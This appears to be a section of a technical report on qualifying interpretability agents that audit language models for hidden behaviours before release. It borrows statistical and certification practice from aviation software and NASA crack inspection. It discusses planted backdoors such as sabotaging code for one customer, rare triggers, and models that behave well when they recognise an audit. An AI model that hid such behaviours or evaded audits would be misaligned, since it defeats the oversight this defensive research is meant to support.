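Someone other than the developer should hold the organisms and count the attempts. Otherwise, an assessor who receives one perfect test record cannot tell whether the developer made other, unreported attempts.

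### Crack inspection in aerospace

Aerospace engineers already use statistical tests to qualify inspections whose results vary. Inspectors use electric currents, ultrasound or fluorescent dye to look for cracks in metal parts. No method finds every crack, so engineers measure the probability of detection, the share of cracks of a given size that the inspection finds. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic Components* (2023) applies where the agency requires a quantitative demonstration of this probability.

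The usual target is 90% detection at 95% confidence. In the simplest demonstration, an inspector must find all 29 cracks in a set of about the same size (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022, *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*). This is the zero-miss test from the first row of the sample-size table. An inspector who detects 90% of such cracks would pass it with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 5%.

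The full method is meant to find "the largest crack the system can miss", rather than the smallest it can find. It uses cracks of many sizes and fits a curve relating size to the probability of detection. For inspections that report only whether there is a crack, the handbook recommends at least 60 sites with cracks and three times as many without.

The test covers the inspectors as well as the equipment. According to the handbook, the inspector is the most significant variable in many applications, and testing only the best one is unacceptable. Parker and colleagues recommend testing at least ten inspectors, chosen at random from those who might do the work. NASA sets its standard crack size so that 90% of inspectors should reach the target of 90% detection at 95% confidence.

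For an agent, random seeds correspond to inspectors. A developer who tests many seeds follows the handbook, while one who submits only the seed that passed is in effect sending only the best inspector. NASA's separate route, in which each inspector qualifies individually, is not a precedent for pinning a seed, because an inspector's skill carries over from one part to the next, whereas a seed that passes one task by luck is no more likely than any other to pass the next.

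The precedent is as strict about process changes as the software rules are about versions. Under the handbook, engineers may not change the process parameters after a demonstration unless another demonstration shows the effect of the change. The handbook allows variation between inspectors but requires a controlled procedure, so it supports dropping the requirement for identical output while keeping the requirement for a fixed version.

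Aircraft inspection practice is more lenient about false alarms than about missed flaws. Parker and colleagues recommend a false alarm rate of at most 1%, demonstrated with only 50% confidence. An inspector can meet this criterion by testing 60 unflawed sites without a false alarm. The handbook calls for at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm if the rate must be below 1%, but 100 results without one show only that the rate is below 3% at 95% confidence. An unnecessary rejection costs money but does not endanger an aircraft, and a developer might also choose to be more lenient about false alarms.

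The handbook also requires unflawed sites to be independent, which is harder to achieve with models. If a developer makes 59 controls by lightly retraining the same base model, a quirk of that model could determine whether all of them or none of them trigger false alarms.

The greatest difference between a crack and a hidden behaviour in a language model is that a crack has a size. NASA's engineers assume that a part contains the largest crack that inspectors might miss, in the worst place and orientation, and check that the part would still last long enough. They can tolerate a miss rate of 10% because the design allows for a missed crack. Nobody can do the same calculation for a hidden behaviour in a language model.

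Wang and colleagues use a technique that might provide part of a scale. They weaken an organism's planted behaviour by averaging its weights with those of the original model. In one organism with an age bias, the behaviour was about as frequent as before when the organism's share of the average was 80%, but fell below the researchers' threshold at 60% or less. A developer could build a series of organisms from faint to strong and plot how often the agent finds each one. The curve would show how faint a behaviour the agent can detect, but a faint behaviour can still be harmful. For example, a model that sabotages code once in 10,000 requests could do more damage than one that flatters every user.

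### The case against failure rates for software

Engineers who work on crack inspection are comfortable with statistics, but those who approve aircraft software have been much more reluctant to use them. DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability because, in the words Daniels and Tudor quote, "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

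Daniels and Tudor argue that many such models treat each run of a program as a coin toss with a constant chance of failure. Ordinary software does not behave this way. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Those hours would have raised confidence in the program without testing how it handles that date.

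The objection has less force against an agent that samples at random. On a given subject model, with everything else fixed, each run with a new seed is an independent trial with the same probability of failure. But differences in difficulty between subject models are not random in this sense. If behaviours are hidden in a new way in the next family of models, the agent could go from missing 2% of them to missing most of them, and the developer could not have foreseen this from any number of earlier tests. A statistical criterion is therefore valid only for the defined use, and the developer has to check that the definition still fits each new subject model.

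An advisory annex to IEC 61508 departs from aviation's view. It lists how many times software must respond correctly, without a failure, to support a reliability claim. At 95% confidence, the number is 300 at the lowest of four safety levels and 300,000 at the highest. The 300 is the table's 299, rounded, so a test for a 1% miss rate would meet only the lowest level.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why nobody can test for much lower failure rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take about 1.1 million years with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

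They also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the testers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. For the same target, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli expect few real-time systems to benefit, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

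An interpretability agent is very slow by this measure, since it may examine only one model a month. Checking its answer is fairly easy because the tester planted the behaviour. If an investigation takes two hours, one machine could run the 299-case test in 25 days, and ten machines could run the 2,995-case test in the same time. The supply of model organisms limits the test far more than running time does, because the developer would have to invent 2,995 different hidden behaviours for the larger one.

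The argument about very low rates still limits what anyone can claim. Suppose a regulator wanted at most one release in a million to have a hidden problem that the agent missed. If one model in ten has a problem, the agent's miss rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and the test would need about 300,000 organisms. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". A miss rate of 5% or 1% is modest enough to test, but other safeguards would have to provide the rest of the risk reduction.

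### Evidence from earlier use

A developer who cannot build enough organisms might point to a good record in real audits. ISO 26262 accepts such evidence for tools, and DO-178C allows product service history as an alternative method for airborne software. Pothon explains that the applicant has to show that the history is relevant, which includes showing that the configuration was known, that any changes during the period are accounted for, and that the environment was similar. DO-178C sets no minimum length, but the more credit the applicant claims, the more history they need.

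Daniels and Tudor are stricter, holding that a reliability claim based on past operation applies only to the same version, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. After a change, operating data must be collected afresh unless someone can justify keeping the old data. The maker of a hosted language model may retire it after a year, while a code checker can stay the same for many years.

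Even a frozen agent would collect evidence slowly, because an audit tests the miss rate only if the subject model has a problem. If one model in ten has a problem, the agent would need about 590 audits to encounter 59 problems, which would take 49 years at one audit a month. Fifty developers who used exactly the same agent and pooled their records would need about a year. Daniels and Tudor object to pooling in general, because running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. This objection matters less for an agent that starts afresh in every investigation.

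Misses also have to be detected, and Daniels and Tudor require an effective system for observing and recording faults. An aircraft's crew may well notice when its software fails, but a model could write insecure code for one customer for years without anyone tracing it to the model. A record of 590 audits with no known miss may only mean that nobody rechecked them. False alarms are easier to count because the developer investigates each report, so evidence from use is better suited to the false-alarm half of the criterion.

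### Whether model organisms resemble real problems

All the sample sizes assume that the organisms are a random sample of the problems the agent will meet. Nobody can draw such a sample without a list of the hidden behaviours in real models, and no such list exists. Suppose the agent misses 2% of planted behaviours but 30% of those that arise in ordinary training. It would have a 30% chance of passing the 59-case test, which uses only planted behaviours. Adding more organisms of the same kind would make the estimate of the 2% miss rate more precise, but would not reveal the higher miss rate for behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

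Crack inspectors face this problem too. The easiest way to make a test specimen is to cut a narrow notch in the metal, but according to the handbook, notches are not enough to judge how a system responds to real fatigue cracks. Parker and colleagues recommend growing cracks by loading the metal, if possible as the part is loaded in service. The handbook warns that unrealistic flaws can make a demonstration "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy".

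Wang and colleagues provide evidence that how an organism is made matters in the same way. They took 80 of the small models with hidden decision rules that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues had released, and trained new versions with the same rules. The released models had learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The new versions learned by direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another.

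Training had degraded the released models. They reached only 86% of the original model's score for ordinary conversation quality, and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The new versions did significantly better on both. The researchers then ran nine interpretability tools on both sets of models. The logit lens, which reads likely next words from a model's intermediate layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

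In a second public collection, with 19 organisms, the logit lens also revealed more about organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Training had damaged some of these organisms much more than others. Two could show the planted behaviour equally often even though one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A developer who checked only for the planted behaviour would have treated the two as equivalent test cases.

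Damaged organisms are not always harder to inspect, so a developer cannot assume that they make a cautious test. Among medical models with a racial bias, a tool that reads words from the model's internal activity revealed more about the bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy. Among those with a gender bias, the same tool revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. The two results use different measures of quality, and neither supports a general rule about which organisms are harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues also stress that these are correlations, so the damage itself may not be what makes a tool work better or worse.

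Some training methods can make the test too easy. A model trained on a narrow set of examples may carry traces of them in its internal activity even when processing unrelated text. For some organisms in the second collection, trained on invented documents about cake baking, the difference from the original model was enough to reveal the subject. An agent that relied on such traces could pass the test and then fail on a behaviour that emerged gradually from a large and varied training set.

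A developer can at least vary the training method in the test. They could divide the organisms among several methods, reject any organisms that have lost too much of the original model's ability, and report the miss rate for each method separately. If the agent misses 1% of behaviours from one method and 20% from another, the average is a poor guide to its miss rate on a real model, and the cautious choice is to apply the limit to the higher rate. Making a separate claim for each method requires 59 organisms per method, or 236 for four methods.

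The handbook's ideal specimen is a part that cracked in service. The equivalent would be an archived version of a model that people later found had a real problem, such as having learned to cheat on programming tests. AI companies could keep such versions and lend them to testers under seal. The collection would still be biased towards problems that people have found, so an agent might do well on all of them and still miss the kind that nobody has found yet.

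## Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool

A developer who cannot obtain enough realistic model organisms can instead leave the interpretability agent unqualified and check what it reports. The answer to two of the three questions in paragraph 9-3 of the FAA's 2003 order is already yes, because the agent can miss a problem and its verdict replaces a required check. The remaining question is whether another verification activity confirms the agent's result. If one does, the agent needs no qualification and the determinism clause does not apply to it. The applicant only has to list the agent in the certification plan and explain why it does not need to be qualified.

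The current aviation rules are more precise about what the check must cover. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that, for a tool that can put an error into the software, verifying the output independently is enough. For a verification tool, the check must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. Suppose a code checker reports three violations in 200 files. A reviewer who reads the three lines can confirm that they break the standard, but not that the rest of the code is clean. To confirm that, the reviewer would have to read all 200 files, which would make the tool unnecessary.

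The ratings in ISO 26262 can lead to a similar result. A tool whose malfunction could hide an error (TI2) is still rated TCL1, and so needs no qualification, if the team has high confidence that the malfunction would be prevented or detected (TD1). A later step in development can provide this confidence. But if the tool's main danger is missing an error, a team that would notice nearly every false alarm but few misses cannot claim TD1.

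### Proof certificates

Aviation researchers have studied this approach for model checkers. A model checker determines whether any sequence of inputs could make a design violate a given property. If it finds a violation, it returns an error trace, which engineers can replay step by step. In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli point out that most model checkers offered no such evidence when they found a design safe, even though they are complex programs and can be wrong. They propose that the model checker also produce a proof certificate, which is a proof of its verdict that a separate program can check.

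A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step illustrates the idea. The property is that the counter never shows 7. Nobody can run the counter forever, and it does not help to assume only that the counter is not at 7 now, because a counter at 5 would reach 7 next. The statement "the counter is even" settles the matter, and anyone can check it:

- **Start:** 0 is even.
- **Step:** if a number is even, so is that number plus 2.
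- **Conclusion:** 7 is not even, so the counter never shows it.

In general, let I describe the starting states, T the allowed steps and P the property. A certificate is a statement φ for which

I(*x*) ⇒ φ(*x*),  φ(*x*) ∧ T(*x*, *x*′) ⇒ φ(*x*′),  and φ(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*).

The certificates that Mebsout and Tinelli use can also look back over several steps instead of one.

Finding φ may take a long search, but checking it is usually much easier. Another run of the search might return "the counter shows 0, 2, 4, 6 or at least 8", which also passes. A run that returned "the counter shows less than 7" would fail, because 6 leads to 8. Variation in the search is harmless because every certificate that passes is correct, which is what the correctness-based reading of determinism requires. Mebsout and Tinelli note that their model checker, Kind 2, may not find the shortest proof because it runs several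 search methods at once.

A logic solver called CVC4 checks the conditions on φ. Because CVC4 is a complex program, it writes out a proof of its result, which a simpler program checks. The translation of the design into logic also needs checking, because a proof about a mistranslated design doesn't show that the real design is correct. Mebsout and Tinelli compared Kind 2's translation with that of JKind, which another team wrote in a different programming language, and used Kind 2 to prove that the two behave alike. They accept that this is evidence that the translation is correct but doesn't guarantee it.

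NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, funded a study of how this would work in certification. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer et al., 2017) investigates whether engineers could qualify the certificate checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout et al., 2017) presents two case studies, one that qualifies Kind 2 itself and one that checks its certificates. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the qualification as simulated, so the study shows how an applicant could make the case but doesn't show that an authority has accepted it. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a similar industrial strategy, which pairs a code generator for real-time applications with a separate verification tool qualified under DO-330.

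Certificates also remove the need for a fixed version of the tool. Mebsout and Tinelli considered proving the model checker itself correct, but someone would have to redo the proofs after every modification. With certificates, a team can replace the model checker and keep the same qualified certificate checker. This would help an auditor who uses a hosted language model that its provider may change or retire. But the team has to generate and check a certificate for every verdict, which Mebsout and Tinelli consider feasible if checking makes the work no more than about ten times slower.

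### Proofs written by language models

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the researchers turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the core program that checks each step, verified them. An assessor who trusts the statements and the kernel does not need to know which version of Claude wrote a proof, at what temperature, or after how many failures.

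The part people have to trust can be small. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions, so people had only about 1/250 as much text to review.

When a checker verifies the output, a bad run wastes time but is unlikely to do more harm than that. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's first attempt to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and that the company succeeded once it gave Claude an additional tool. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the successful attempt, in which Claude worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. Unless Lean's own checker has a fault, neither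 attempt could have ended with an accepted proof of something false.

A proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what people think it means. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with Lean proofs on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that these proofs do not show that the formal statements match every claim in the papers, or that an attack that is faster in theory is practical. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a similar gap in software. Testing found no memory errors in the proved code over 105 million executions, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier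 to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement and model of the system.

### Experiments in place of proofs

For most interpretability reports, an experiment has to take the place of a proof. An experiment gives weaker support because it covers only the cases tested, but, as with a proof, it does not matter how the agent reached the claim.

Suppose the agent reports that a feature becomes active when a text names the customer. The developer can collect 200 new texts, 100 that name the customer and 100 that name other companies, and write down the prediction before running the subject model. If the feature is active in 97 of the texts that name the customer and 2 of the others, the claim holds for texts like these. A simple program can run this check because it only has to match a name. If the agent had instead described the feature as "commercial relationships", a person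 or another language model would have to decide which texts fit, and the scores that language models give such descriptions can change greatly with the choice of texts. The developer should therefore have the agent phrase its claims so that a simple program can test them.

The developer can use activation patching to check a claim about what a component does. If the agent reports that one component carries the customer's name to the place where the model writes code, the developer replaces that component's output with its output from a prompt about another customer. The insecure code should then become rarer, and the drop should be larger than when the developer patches other components in the same way. If nothing changes, the claim may still be partly right, because a second component could be carrying the same information. A successful intervention shows that the component contributes to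 the behaviour, but the agent's description may still omit other things the component does.

A reported hidden behaviour is often the easiest finding to check, because the developer can try to elicit it. They could request 300 pieces of code for the named customer and 300 for others, then run a conventional security scanner on all of them. If the scanner finds flaws in 90 pieces for the named customer and 6 for the others, this confirms the reported behaviour, even if the agent guessed. It doesn't establish a motive, so a report that the model wants to harm the customer would need further evidence. The check can also fail to confirm a true report. If the model misbehaves in one request out of 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

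### Agreement with published explanations

Checking the agent's report against what human researchers have published about the same model looks like less work. Haklay and colleagues tested this approach on six circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

| Task for the subject model | Subject model | Components | Groups in the published analysis |
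|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia 160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA 7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent described each component, and Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones. The agent's results were competitive with the human analyses but usually did not match them perfectly. A much simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one step, scored about as well. The agent had also designed new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held more widely, but this work did not count towards its score because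 only the final descriptions were compared.

Memorisation made the agreement harder to interpret. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name task, it listed the circuit's components by position and described their roles without running any experiments. During the investigations, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms. Its answers were imperfect, so the scores gave no reason to suspect memorisation. On the box task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one but showed no sign of having memorised the paper.

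To find out whether the agent used its measurements at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled values:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy barely fell at lower values of α but dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7. The drop shows that memory alone did not produce the answers. The stability at lower values could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that it recovered the pattern despite the noise.

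They also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should leave the subject model's output almost unchanged. Each head has one part that determines which tokens it reads and another that determines what it passes on. Haklay and colleagues exchanged these parts separately between every pair of heads, measured how much the predicted next words changed on 40 prompts, and took the average change as the distance between the heads. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

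(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the heads in a group are interchangeable with each other but not with heads outside the group. On the five tasks for which Haklay and colleagues report it, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the experts' groupings, but on Pythia there was almost no relation.

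The test is an improvement because memorising a paper does not change how the heads behave when someone exchanges them. But it checks only the grouping, so replacing every group's description with nonsense would not change the score. Choosing among repeated attempts is also riskier with this test than with a proof checker. Haklay and colleagues, who had 15 groupings for each task, suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs. Picking one of 15 proofs that passed would be harmless, since all of them are correct. With 15 groupings, luck may account for part of the best score, and even the best grouping for the box task scored below zero.

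The researchers gave the agent only components that already belonged to a circuit, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find, which is the main question in a release audit.

### Why a clean verdict is harder to confirm

Let B(*x*) mean that the subject model misbehaves on input *x*. A finding and a clean verdict then make very different claims:

- **Finding:** B(*x*) is true for at least one *x*.
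- **Clean verdict:** B(*x*) is false for every *x*.

One input can prove the finding, but testing can prove the clean verdict only by covering every possible input. That is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

In software security, it is easier to confirm the vulnerabilities a model reports than to determine how many it missed. In an update on Glasswing, its security programme, Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6%. They could not tell from this how many vulnerabilities the model had missed. Measuring that would require projects whose vulnerabilities were already known.

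*Proof Certificates*, in the Kind 2 manual, explains that model checkers had the same asymmetry. Certificates removed it by using statements like "the counter is even", which cover infinitely many steps at once. An auditor would need two things to do the same for a language model. The first is an exact property to prove. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the general point that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". "The model has no hidden behaviour" is not exact in the way that "the counter never shows 7" is. The developer could choose a narrower property, such as never writing code that lets attackers insert database commands, but part of the agent's job is to find problems that nobody has thought to list.

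The other requirement is a statement φ about the network that is strong enough to imply the property and simple enough to check. Finding one for a model with billions of weights would probably require a nearly full explanation of how the model works. A proof might be possible for a small network or a narrow property, but that would not be enough to base a release decision on.

This limitation is serious because a clean verdict is the result the developer most needs to rely on. If the agent reports insecure code, the developer confirms it, retrains the model and runs the agent again until it finds nothing. The argument for releasing the model then depends on that last report, which is the only one left unconfirmed even if the developer checks every finding. The DO-178C wording for verification tools leads to the same conclusion, since confirming the agent's findings does not show that it found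 all the insecure code.

There are other ways to confirm the clean verdict, but they are laborious or weak. Human analysts could repeat the whole search, but then the agent would have saved no work. A second agent could repeat it, but if neither agent is qualified, the two together earn no credit under Pothon's rule. Monitoring after release might reveal what the agent missed, and under ISO 26262 a high chance of detection would count in the tool's favour. But the monitoring would have to catch the problem before it did harm, and a developer who trusted it to do that would have little need for the agent's verdict.

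### A record of the search

Supporters of output checking can reply that the agent could attach a record of everything it searched. The claim would then change from "this model has no hidden behaviour" to "these experiments revealed none", which an assessor can check. The scaffold should write the record, because the language model might leave out an experiment or describe one it never ran. A simple program could then replay the experiments, compare the results with the logged ones, and confirm that nothing on the agreed list is missing. The developer would have to qualify this program, but it would be ordinary software with a fixed version.

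For a narrow question, such a record can be strong evidence. Suppose the developer has 5,000 customers and worries that the model might write insecure code for one of them. The record shows 20 requests for each customer, 100,000 in all, and a scanner found no flaws in the resulting code. If the model wrote insecure code for some customer 30% of the time, and the scanner caught every flaw, the chance of finding no flaws across that customer's 20 requests would be only 0.08%. The assessor can draw this conclusion without trusting the agent.

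The same record would be much weaker evidence against a rarer behaviour. If the model wrote insecure code for one customer 1% of the time, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 requests for that customer returned secure code. The search would also miss a trigger that requires two customers' names in the same prompt. Testing each of the roughly 12.5 million pairs of customers 20 times would take 250 million requests, and would still miss triggers that aren't customer names, such as a date or a phrase in the code.

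Structural coverage, a related measure in software engineering, shows how much of a program the tests have exercised. The FAA's order gives a tool that reports such coverage as an example of a verification tool. Coverage reveals code that no test has reached, although it does not prove that the exercised code is correct. This is possible because a program has a finite list of statements and branches. A language model has no agreed equivalent of such a list. An agent could inspect every feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and accurately report "100% of features inspected", but much of the model could still be unexamined, because a dictionary trained with a different seed would contain features that the first one lacks.

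A complete record also does not show that the agent interpreted the results correctly. The log may contain signs of a problem in an experiment that the agent dismissed. A person or a newer agent can reread the log without repeating the experiments, and anything they find becomes a positive finding that they can check. The record helps less if the subject model behaved well because it recognised the audit as a test. Replaying the same prompts would then produce the same good behaviour and match the record.

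The record is most useful alongside a measured miss rate. A miss rate from model organisms applies to a real audit only if the agent searched the same way in both, and the record lets an assessor check this. If the agent ran 40 experiments on every model organism but stopped after 6 on the model awaiting release, the assessor can reject the clean verdict without knowing whether it is true. Even if the searches match, the assessor needs the miss rate to judge how far to trust a clean verdict, and that rate has to be measured by testing the agent.
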